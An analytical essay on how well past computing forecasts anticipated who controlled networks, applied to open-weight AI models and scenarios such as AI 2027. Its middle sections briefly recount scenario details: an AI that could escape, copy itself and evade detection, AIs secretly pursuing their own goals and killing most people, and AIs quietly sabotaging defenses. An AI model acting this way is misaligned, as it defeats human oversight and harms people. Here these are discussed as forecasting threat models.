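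The forecasters' most common mistake was about who would control the network. They expected a telephone company, an official committee or a publisher to decide what it would carry, but nobody did so on the internet for about two decades. The critics' charge that planners overlook the edge of the network is therefore much stronger for control than for technology.

### The end-to-end argument

The internet's design explains much of this. The MIT computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave the reasoning behind it in their 1984 paper *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. Their main example is a file sent from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk, splits it into packets and sends them over the network. The second reassembles the packets and writes the file to its own disk. Errors can occur at any step, including on the disks and in memory, so even a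 network that delivered every packet perfectly could not guarantee a correct file.

The two computers therefore have to check the file themselves. The sender calculates a checksum, a number derived from the file's contents. The receiver reads back what it has stored and calculates the checksum again. If the two numbers differ, the sender repeats the transfer. This check also catches the network's errors, so the network does not have to be perfect.

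A reliable network still saves time. If each packet has a probability *p* of going wrong and the file has *n* packets, the whole transfer succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When one packet in a thousand fails, a file of 1,000 packets takes 2.7 attempts on average, and a file of 10,000 packets takes about 22,000. Making the network fairly reliable is therefore worthwhile, but Saltzer and colleagues justify doing so only as a way to improve performance. They apply the same reasoning to encryption, duplicate messages and confirmation of delivery.

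"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes programmers who trusted their network too much. The network checked packets on every link but not inside the machines that joined the links. One of those machines occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data, and it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code before anyone noticed. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

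This engineering argument also affects who can introduce a new service. If the network only moves packets, an inventor can write a program for the computers at each end, and the network's operator doesn't have to approve it or even know about it. On Prestel, by contrast, every page had 24 lines of 40 characters, with the top line reserved for the supplier's name and the price, and a supplier who wanted a different kind of page had to persuade British Telecom.

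Email spread in this way. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the company that had built the ARPANET's switches, combined a program for leaving messages on a shared computer with one for copying files between computers. Nobody had asked for it, and the switches needed no changes. Within two years email made up about three-quarters of the ARPANET's traffic. Larry Roberts, who planned the network so that researchers could use distant computers, had written in 1967 that messages were not an important reason to build it. Tomlinson's employer was an insider, but his invention depended only on access to computers connected to the network.

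The web needed even less permission to spread. Berners-Lee wrote one program to serve documents and another to display them, and released both publicly in 1991. Two people could use the web once they had installed these programs, and the telephone companies that carried their packets didn't need to plan for it.

### Why planners miss new uses

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls this quality generativity, meaning a system's capacity to produce unexpected changes through contributions that nobody filters. He says a system is more generative if it makes difficult jobs easier, adapts to many tasks, is easy to learn, is easy to obtain, and lets people pass their improvements on to others. A personal computer does well on all five. Nobody could list in advance all the uses of a computer on the internet, as Knight-Ridder could for a Viewtron terminal, which was useful only for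 Viewtron.

Generativity explains why a planner's list will be incomplete, but not what is missing or when it will appear. It is therefore a better reason to use wide error bars than to favor any particular forecast.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, explains where the missing items come from. Manufacturers look for products they can sell to many people, while users invent things because they need them. Users also know details of their work that are hard to explain to a manufacturer, which von Hippel calls "sticky" information. Berners-Lee fits this account. Physicists came to CERN from around the world with incompatible computers and then left, and the laboratory kept losing track of what they had done. Market research on videotex would not have turned up this problem. Gateway's trial, for example, gave 300 Californian households a free service that the company had already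 designed, and recorded which parts they used.

But user innovation is common in some fields and rare in others. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) traced important inventions to whoever first developed them. Users developed 77% of those in scientific instruments but only 6% of those in tractor shovels, where manufacturers developed nearly all of them. Users contribute most where they have the skill and tools to build what they want. The early internet was an extreme case, since many of its users were programmers.

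### Public money, Minitel and the platforms

Governments funded much of the internet's early development. ARPA paid for the ARPANET and for TCP/IP, and the National Science Foundation paid for the backbone that followed. The web was invented at CERN, which European governments fund, and Mosaic, the browser that made it popular in 1993, came from a publicly funded computing center at the University of Illinois. Russell argues that decades of subsidy gave TCP/IP a commercial advantage, and that government money also shielded its designers from the politics that slowed OSI. A central funder can evidently support innovation at the edges of a network, provided it doesn't insist on choosing how the network is used.

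France went further, and its central plan worked. The state telephone company gave households a small terminal called the Minitel, at first to replace the printed telephone directory. According to NTIA, there were 120,000 terminals at the end of 1983 and 3.4 million four years later, when the system offered more than 7,300 services. The United States had about five times as many telephone lines but less than a third as many consumer videotex subscribers. Each terminal cost the company $309 to make, distribute and connect. It brought in $92 a year and cost $22 a year to maintain, so it paid for itself in about four and a half years. Minitel eventually reached about nine million terminals and ran until 2012.

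Minitel succeeded partly because the planners did not control everything. Outside firms ran the services on their own computers, and the telephone company collected the fees and passed on a share. Nobody had planned for chat, which became the most lucrative use. Accounts usually trace it to a newspaper's service in Strasbourg, where users turned a help feature into a way to message each other. By 1987, according to American newspaper publishers who studied the system, messaging brought in 70 to 80% of the revenue from the main category of paid services. But the terminals could not run programs, so users could not improve them as they could a personal computer. In 1997 France's prime minister warned that Minitel might hold back newer applications.

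The internet has also become more centralized. Its operators added firewalls, which block unfamiliar traffic, and devices that rewrite addresses. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, counts both among the challenges to the original design. One reason for these additions is that users could no longer mostly trust each other, as the early users could. *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* notes that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, after spammers and other hostile users had arrived.

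Much of the control has since passed to companies that run services on top of the network. Google, Netflix, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for more than half of all internet traffic in 2021, according to the measurement firm Sandvine. Apple decides which programs people can get from its app store, which gives it power over new services much like the power AT&T once had over equipment. Zittrain warned in 2008 that viruses and spam would drive people toward locked devices, whose makers control which programs run on them.

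The planners of the 1980s were therefore partly right to expect that people would get their information through a few large companies, though it took about thirty years and the companies were different ones. Google started as a research project by two graduate students and Facebook started in a student's room at Harvard, and neither needed a telephone company's permission.

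## How far the computing record applies to AI

The computer utility, OSI and videotex are famous because they disappointed people, and few writers retell forecasts that came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complained that both sides of the argument about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked examples. People who think it works list a few old predictions that look prescient, and people who think it doesn't list a few that failed badly.

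Gordon Bell made both accurate and inaccurate forecasts in a 1972 lecture at MIT, which he looked back on in *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk from the late 1990s. He had said that every decade would bring a new, cheaper kind of computer and that chip companies would end up making computers, which was largely right. He had also said that chips would improve for six more years and then level off, but a quarter of a century later their performance was still doubling every 18 months. In the talk, Bell also quoted Watson's world market for five computers as a real prediction from 1943, apparently unaware that the story is apocryphal.

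### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

A fairer test is to grade every item on a complete list of forecasts, including the dull ones. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, graded a list of 100 innovations described as very likely by the end of the century. The list came from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener.

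Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how eight experts rated each of the 100 forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45 passed. The widespread use of computers in business ranked near the top and human hibernation near the bottom. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of such estimates, so they were far too confident. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, regraded the list and similarly found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

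*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked about 300 forecasts from many sources. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. It recorded nine attributes of each forecast, and only the method and the horizon made a significant difference. Quantitative methods did best at predicting when an event would happen, and experts did best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

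The evidence that forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons is mixed. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger study in 2012 that checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that short-range ones did better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). But Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found a success rate of 34% at ten years and 36% beyond twenty.

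Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, gave forecasts much higher scores under a more generous rule. They took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed. A working system anywhere in the world counted, even an experimental one, and the scientists could give partial credit.

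| Study | Forecasts scored | Result | Computing and information technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | About 45% accurate | About 80% accurate |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% successful up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond | More accurate than other fields |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Average score 0.76 | 0.87, against 0.65 for physical technologies |
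| Mullins | 435, of which 128 concerned technology | 37% successful for technology | Not separated |

The studies' rules differ too much for their scores to be compared. But in all three studies that separated computing from other fields, forecasts about computing did better. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. The economist John Kay says electronics was the one large area where extrapolating from 1966 would have predicted too little change.

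These results are evidence against any claim that experts are especially bad at foreseeing computing. They are weaker evidence against the critics' actual charge, because "pervasive business use of computers" counts as correct whether the computers are mainframes or desktop machines. Greenberger's essay would also score well on this basis. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is more relevant to the charge. Fewer than half of the American predictions in that study had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. The videotex forecasters also had trouble predicting effects.

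The studies also grade only what forecasters wrote down. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work, since failing to foresee a technology can do as much harm as wrongly predicting one. Bell gives an example from 1969, when a panel of experts forecast the next 15 years of computing for the US Navy. Computer memory then consisted of tiny magnetic rings, which seemed likely to last through the 1970s, but memory chips replaced them within the decade. That surprise came from the chip industry, however, not from hobbyists. A list of missed inventions could therefore support the critics only if it recorded who made each one.

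### Karpathy, Zuckerberg and Mozilla

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, compared today's language models with the time-sharing systems of the 1960s. He explained that models are expensive to run, so they sit in data centers and many users share them over a network. He said that "the personal computing revolution hasn't happened yet because it's just not economical", but saw early signs of one in people who ran models on Apple's Mac mini computers.

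Karpathy also pointed out two differences. Training a model costs so much, and depends on so many research secrets, that the labs resemble chip factories as well as utilities. Governments and large companies were the first to use computers, whereas ChatGPT reached ordinary people almost at once. The second difference probably weakens the analogy, because the hobbyists of 1975 built their own computers partly because they had no other way to get one, but anyone can now use a leading model for a small monthly fee.

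Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose a different precedent in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Large companies once sold their own closed versions of the operating system Unix. Then a rival system, Linux, overtook them, at first because it was free and anyone could change it, and later because so many people had improved it. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop in a similar way. He also expected Meta's open-weight Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they did not.

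Meta then turned toward closed models. It said in August 2026 that it would release weights again (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*), and in October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. But *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, citing security and performance. This differs from Linux, whose maintainers keep no better version for themselves.

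Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares open AI with the web in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes there that an open community prevented a single company from controlling how people reached the web, and that "the same play is running again, one layer up."

Microsoft's browser had more than 90% of the market in the early 2000s. Firefox, developed by volunteers and the nonprofit Mozilla, took back some of that share and helped to break Microsoft's hold on the web, but most people now use Google's Chrome. Mozilla has also long earned most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

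### Components, copies and changes

A small firm could enter the computer business in 1975 because it could buy the part that was hardest to make, the processor. The 6502, which Apple later used in the Apple II, cost $25. Open-weight models likewise provide a small AI firm with the hardest part, and many are free to download. But hobbyists can't train a leading model from scratch, just as they couldn't make microprocessors.

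Early personal computer users and developers could not change the microprocessor they had bought. Bricklin and Frankston wrote VisiCalc for a fixed chip, and the personal computer still flourished. Users of an open model can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, so in this respect open models offer users and independent developers more than the early personal computer did.

Open-weight models offer their users less than Linux does. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the correction to its maintainers, and everybody gets it in the next version. Karpathy compares a fine-tuned model to a change that a programmer saves in a shared code repository, but two groups that fine-tune the same model usually end up with two separate models and can't simply combine their changes as programmers can. Linux users can also carry on without its maintainers because they have the source code,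 while users of an open-weight model rarely have what they would need to train its successor. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The computing record is a closer match for the permanence of open models. Meta can't take back weights that people have downloaded, just as Intel couldn't take back chips it had sold. British Telecom, by contrast, could close its Prestel service for everybody. Developers who run their own copies of a model also don't need permission to offer a new service, much as programmers on the internet didn't have to ask the telephone company.

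### The cost of running a model

The owner of an Apple II could use it for another hour at almost no cost, but running a large model at home is more demanding. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta promises to bring the model to Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, the piece of text it produces at each step. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill 408 gigabytes, and the computer has to read about 21 gigabytes from memory for every token.

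This reading is usually what limits the speed when one person uses a model. A data center can process many people's requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. If a reading costs *R* and *n* requests share it, the cost per request is

*R* / *n*,

until the processor can no longer keep up with the arithmetic. The saving is smaller for a model such as Muse Spark Open, because different requests use different parts of it. Even so, this part of the cost can fall faster with sharing than Grosch's law implied, which was only as 1/√*n*. The line charges that held back time-sharing have also nearly disappeared. On running costs, the case for centralized computing is therefore better than it was in the 1960s.

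Falling AI prices help customers of a central service as much as people who run models on their own machines. According to Mozilla, the price of using the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, which means it halved roughly every seven and a half months. Small computers beat mainframes because they became the cheaper source of computing, and a general fall in the price of computing would not have been enough.

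People who want to run a model themselves still have to accept a weaker one. On an index that combines several tests, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. Some users have good reasons to do so. Farmers in East Africa, for example, diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, which they couldn't do with a model in a data center.

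### Who pays for the next model

The analogy is weakest on money. In computing, sales to computer makers paid for the next, better chip. Suppose a chip company spends $10 million on a design and earns $5 above production costs on each chip. It recovers the $10 million after two million sales, and each new computer maker that buys the chip helps it get there sooner. Albright describes a general loop in which falling costs let more people learn and contribute, and their contributions keep costs falling.

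The developer of an open-weight model may spend hundreds of millions of dollars and earns nothing from free downloads, so it needs another reason to continue. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that Meta did not make its living by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's technology, as it depended on Apple's phones. Such reasons can change quickly with a company's strategy, as Meta's later turn toward closed models shows. Other developers earn money by running their open models for customers. Mozilla records that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such increase for an open model.

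Defenders of the analogy can reply that microprocessors also came from a few firms. Intel, Motorola, Zilog and MOS Technology supplied most of the early personal computers, and the IBM PC and its many imitators relied on Intel's designs. Chip factories later became so expensive that only a handful of companies could build the most advanced ones, yet people kept inventing new uses for computers. This is a good answer to the objection that open models have few suppliers, but it doesn't answer the objection about money, because Intel's income depended on selling to everybody.

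A better answer is that model weights are permanent. A computer maker whose supplier stopped shipping chips would soon have had nothing to sell, but an AI firm can keep copying a model forever. If open releases stopped, the firm would lose access to newer models. If open models were four months behind closed ones at that point, and closed models kept improving, the lag would be 16 months a year later. Edge innovation could continue on the old models for some time, particularly in jobs they already do well enough.

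Public money could also fund open models, as it funded TCP/IP, so that they would not depend on a company's generosity. A Swiss consortium has used public supercomputers to train a national model, and has released its weights, data and training code. It is less clear whether any government will pay to stay near the frontier, which depends largely on the gap in computing power.

### A reason to look, not a probability

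The failures of the computer utility, videotex and OSI don't give the odds that today's lab-centered forecasts will fail too. If there were 30 forecasts of central control and the other 27 came true, the failure rate would be only 10%, and people would still tell the same three stories. Factories did give up their own generators for central power stations, as Greenberger's generation knew, but nobody tells that story as a warning. Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasts of central control came true. Fye and colleagues' nine attributes include the method, the horizon and the field of technology, but not whether the forecaster expected central or dispersed control.

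The computing record is more useful for identifying where AI forecasts are likely to be wrong than for estimating by how much. Computing forecasters have been fairly good at predicting what would exist, but worse at predicting how people would use it and who would control it. Their omissions have hardly been studied, so a forecaster who reads about Prestel and adds ten percentage points to the chance that open models will matter has no basis for that figure. It would make more sense to check the AI forecasts for assumptions about people outside the labs.

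## What AI scenarios and forecasting models assume about open models

In 2025 Dickson looked for mentions of open models in three well-known AI scenarios and found very few. *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* never mentions them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* mentions them briefly, mainly to predict that closed models will pull away from them. Dickson wrote that *AI 2027* does not mention open models at all, though it uses the term "open source" once, in passing.

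Dickson was right about the term "open source" but missed one open model. The term appears once in *AI 2027*, in the more hopeful of its two endings, as something activists talk about. In early 2026, several public models, one of them with open weights, match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model of late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. A footnote implies that about eight months separate the two OpenBrain releases, so in the scenario an open model catches up with the best public one in about eight months or less. No open model appears after that, though the scenario runs to 2030. Dickson's complaint therefore holds for the later years, which matter most because that is when the models become dangerous.

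### What happens to everyone else

Counting words is a crude test, because a scenario can describe events that would affect open models without mentioning those models. In 2025 many of the best open models came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In *AI 2027* the Chinese government begins nationalizing AI research in mid-2026, and within a year the best researchers work for a collective under a fictional company called DeepCent. In the hopeful ending, the American president shuts down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five main domestic rivals in November 2027 and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

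Dickson wrote that leaving out open models would be more defensible if the scenarios explained why such models would go away. *AI 2027* includes two events that could end open releases, but it doesn't use either as an explanation. In its darker ending, the American rivals are never shut down, and the scenario doesn't specify whether any of them publishes weights.

The scenario covers computing power more thoroughly. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. The government could raise OpenBrain's share to 50% by taking over its rivals' data centers. Another 20% is in American clusters that are too small, too busy or too insecure to merge. The scenario doesn't describe what runs on those clusters, though together they have as much computing power as OpenBrain has before any takeover.

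Anyone with such a cluster could run downloaded weights, so a forecaster who wanted to include open models could start with those clusters. But the hardware would limit who could run them. The file for Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model of early 2027, is about 2.5 terabytes, roughly six times the size of Meta's Muse Spark Open at 4 bits per parameter, which already needs a very powerful desktop computer.

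*AI 2027* also has many small firms, but they are OpenBrain's customers. In late 2026 OpenBrain sells a cheap model that customers can easily fine-tune, and in 2027 startups use Agent-3-mini to flood the market with new apps. OpenBrain's research doesn't use anything they invent. The scenario's reason is that brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did with its open-weight V3 model, but by the end of 2027 AIs do all the research, and whoever has the most chips can run the most AIs.

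This reasonably answers the charge that forecasters miss edge innovation, but only for the period after AI takes over the research. Before that, OpenBrain depends on ideas that people published. For example, one of the breakthroughs behind Agent-3 lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and the scenario illustrates it with a 2024 paper from Meta. Meta is too large to count as an edge developer, but anyone could read its paper.

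### The argument over a year's delay

Dickson argued that open models can be more dangerous than better closed ones because it is much harder to control what people do with them. North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model, but they have hackers, soldiers and computers. They might use a year-old open model aggressively if they feared that the balance of power was about to shift against them permanently. Dickson also thought that slowing down the leading labs could increase this danger. It might make a lab less likely to lose control of its AI, but it would also give people more time to misuse open models before "the superintelligent AI policeman" arrives.

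In the comments, Dickson pressed Kokotajlo on dates. In the hopeful ending, OpenBrain tests a model called Safer-3 in February 2028 and asks it for the most dangerous thing it could do. The model produces a plan for making mirror life, an organism built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, which would probably destroy the biosphere. With open models a year behind, almost anyone could get such a plan by February 2029, yet the problem never comes up in the story.

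Kokotajlo accepted that in 2028 a minor lab might release an open model as capable as Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, but thought the obvious risks might deter the lab. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public, partly because its safety team finds that the model might be able to escape, hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. An open release would let anyone download a model with similar capabilities.

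Kokotajlo was counting on the far stronger systems of 2028 to catch terrorists, especially once those systems had access to American intelligence data. If someone did release mirror life, he expected the systems to provide a way to stop it or, failing that, to "keep people safe as the biosphere gets wrecked."

Dickson asked for surveys or papers to support the claim that a year's delay makes a model irrelevant. Kokotajlo replied that it follows from the takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, in *AI 2027*, and cited the scenario's own research. He added that he knew of no survey on takeoff speeds and would not trust one, because so few people had thought seriously about the subject.

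A little arithmetic shows how much depends on speed. Suppose a closed model first has a dangerous ability at time *t*, open models follow after a lag *L*, and strong defenses are ready at time *D*. People can then misuse the ability without facing those defenses for a period of

*D* − (*t* + *L*),

or not at all if the result is zero or less. In *AI 2027*, *t* is July 2027 for detailed help with a biological weapon. *D* is roughly June 2028, when superintelligent systems are spreading through the economy and the military. With a lag of one year, an open model with the same ability arrives in July 2028, just after the defenses, and Kokotajlo is right. With the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured on its general index, it arrives in November 2027, and the world is exposed for about seven months.

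A four-month lag may be too short for the scenario, which puts even OpenBrain's commercial rivals three to nine months behind, and the lag may change as progress speeds up. But the result depends just as much on *D*. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it plausible that the progress they assign to 2027 could take up to five times as long. If the defenses were delayed in proportion, the 11 months between Agent-3-mini and those defenses would become 55, and a one-year lag would leave the world exposed for more than three and a half years. Leaving out open models is therefore fairly well justified on the scenario's own timeline, but poorly justified on the slower ones they also consider plausible.

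Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the defenders using their systems for this purpose everywhere, including in countries that don't trust the United States, and on the systems cooperating. In the darker ending, the systems secretly pursue their own goals and kill nearly everyone in 2030. They would probably still stop a terrorist who threatened their data centers, but open models hardly affect that outcome.

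Dickson assumes that developers will keep publishing strong models after the dangers become obvious, and that attackers can turn a model's advice into a working weapon. His example of such a developer was Meta, which he called "extremely ideologically committed" to open releases. Meta's later turn toward closed models shows that such a commitment can weaken.

### Does everyone else stand still?

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader objection in *My response to AI 2027*, published three months after the scenario. He questioned whether the leading AI could become so powerful while everyone else's defenses stayed about the same. In the darker ending, the AI kills most people within hours using biological weapons. But by then the world has had cures for most diseases for about a year, and people with such advanced medicine should also be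 much better at detecting and blocking an engineered germ.

China is an exception, since DeepCent stays two or three months behind OpenBrain for much of 2027 and has its own superhuman AI in early 2028. The rest of the world mostly watches. In the hopeful ending, European leaders call for their own AI effort but are unable to build one.

A supporter of the scenario can reply that the new medicine comes from the same AIs that are planning the attack. Those AIs could delay important defenses or make them slightly faulty. Buterin's objection therefore works only if some capable AI is independent of the leader. Open models are an obvious source of such an AI, and they would help defenders as well as attackers, though Dickson's post is mostly about the attackers.

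An independent AI would also have to be good enough, which depends on how the leader's advantage develops. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets larger. *AI 2027* assumes faster-than-exponential growth. In its scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and about 50 times as fast in September 2027. In August 2027, the speed-up is 25-fold at OpenBrain but only tenfold at DeepCent.

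### Would another variable change the dates?

The scenario is based on two quantitative forecasts, both of which cover only OpenBrain. One estimates when the company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters extend this trend, then add time for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

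The other forecast covers what happens after the superhuman coder arrives. For each step toward superintelligence, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need on their own, *H*, and how many times faster AI makes the work, *m*. In simplified form, the step takes

*T* = *H* / *m*.

At *m* = 25, five years of human research takes about ten weeks.

Neither forecast has a variable for discoveries by other developers. To see what one might do, suppose that a share *f* of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress would normally come from ideas that outsiders publish, and that AI speeds up only the company's own research. Its algorithms then improve

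(1 − *f*) × *m* + *f*

times as fast as they would without AI. Take *f* to be 20%, purely as an illustration. At the scenario's speed-up for early 2026, *m* = 1.5, outsiders supply about 14% of the progress. At *m* = 25 they supply about 1%. If outsiders have open models that make their own research ten times as fast, their share at that point rises to about 9%.

Outside inventions could therefore change when the superhuman coder arrives, but would have much less effect on the dates of later milestones. If outsiders stopped publishing before AI sped up any research, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress would slow by a fifth in this example. Its overall progress would slow by only a tenth, because the scenario attributes half of all progress to computing power. This modest effect would be larger if *f* were larger, or if outsiders made a discovery that the company could not have made itself.

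Open models could also delay the leader by taking customers whose money it needs to buy chips. This did not happen on any large scale in 2025. In a survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median of 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of that year. The labs reached $30.4 billion, even though DeepSeek and others were giving strong models away. The labs might have earned more without free competitors, but ignoring those competitors would not have led forecasters to overestimate the labs' revenue.

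Competition has a clearer effect on when the public gets a capability. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after other public models catch up with Agent-0, and it releases Agent-3-mini after its American rivals release models nearly as good as the automated coder it had six months earlier. Both releases are responses to competition, including the one that frightens the government. Stronger open models could bring such releases forward by months, even if they had no effect on when OpenBrain built its own models. So adding a variable for other developers would improve forecasts of who has a capability and what they do with it more than forecasts of when it first exists.

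### Forecasts that include open models

In *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations varies how fast AI progresses and how concentrated that progress is, and open models matter most where progress is slow. In one scenario, The Plateau, a shortage of data holds back the leading models, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source advances. By 2027 the most interesting work is on small, cheap models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a one-year lag makes open models irrelevant only when progress is fast.

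Other forecasters treat open releases as events to predict. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) keeps a public record of an annual review's forecasts, which its writers grade a year later. Of 69 graded since 2018, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Several concern open models or local AI:

| Prediction | Made in | Grade | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
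| An open alternative beats OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | 2024 | Hit | DeepSeek's R1 did so on three tests |
| Apple's research speeds up the move to AI on personal devices | 2024 | Miss | Apple shipped such features, but its research did not drive the trend |
| A major lab returns to open frontier models to win over the US administration | 2025 | Hit | Poolside and Nvidia released weights, and Reflection promised to |

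The last grade is generous. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* had defined a clear success as a major frontier lab releasing, or promising to release, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly presenting this as good for American competitiveness or policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 did not qualify, because they came before the prediction and were a tier below the frontier. Nvidia is mainly a chip company, and Poolside and Reflection are much smaller than the leading labs. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open would have been a better example.

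Even so, these forecasters did take open models into account. In 2024 they expected an open model to overtake a leading closed one on reasoning tests, and one did within months. In *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, they also gave a reason to expect more releases. Every developer who installs a country's open model brings tools and expertise to that country's technology, so governments have an interest in open weights whether or not the labs releasing them make money. A forecaster who looks only at the labs' finances would miss that interest.

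But a list of separate events can't show how one leads to another. The prediction about o1 was correct, but it included no estimate of what people would do with the winning model. None of the nine open forecasts for 2027 concerns a release of open weights. The closest is a prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. If the thieves published the weights, people could download the model even though its developer hadn't decided to release it.

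The survey that Epoch AI analyzed had no questions about open models. AI Digest designed it to track something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*. Its 11 questions covered five benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), four categories of risk, the three labs' revenue and public concern about AI. The risk questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models.

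The median forecasts were very accurate on some benchmarks. For example, forecasters expected a top score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%. They were less accurate about consequences. They underestimated revenue and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. The forecasters of computing also had trouble predicting effects. Nobody asked the 421 forecasters when a downloadable model would reach any of these levels, so the survey can't show whether they would have underestimated open models too.

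### Bond prices and model releases

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Economists have therefore looked for investors' beliefs about AI in the yields of long-term bonds, the annual returns that investors get for lending. People have less reason to save if they expect to become very rich or to die in a catastrophe. When either outcome looks more likely, they should demand higher yields on 30-year bonds.

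A 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found the opposite. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models, nearly all of them closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis with open models added, covering 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025.

Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so Björkegren used a regression to avoid attributing one release's effect to another. The regression splits each day's change in yield into a general trend, a separate effect for every release whose period includes that day, and random noise. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a typical release.

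The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around a closed release and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around an open one. If open and closed releases had the same effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Across all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancel out. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions but only about half as far, so part of the difference seems to come from expectations about inflation.

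Whether a model's weights were open explained the movements more consistently than any other factor Björkegren tested. The others were the model's test score, its distance from the best model of the day, whether forecasters moved their dates for general AI after its release, and, for open models, its country. Open models are usually weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese, so these differences might have explained the result.

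If investors saw open models only as late copies of closed ones, an open release should have had little effect, or a weaker effect in the same direction. A movement in the opposite direction suggests that they expect open models to have different consequences, but it doesn't show which ones. Open models might raise expectations of growth or of catastrophe, and both would push yields up. They might also encourage ordinary companies to borrow for their own AI systems, which would raise interest rates too.

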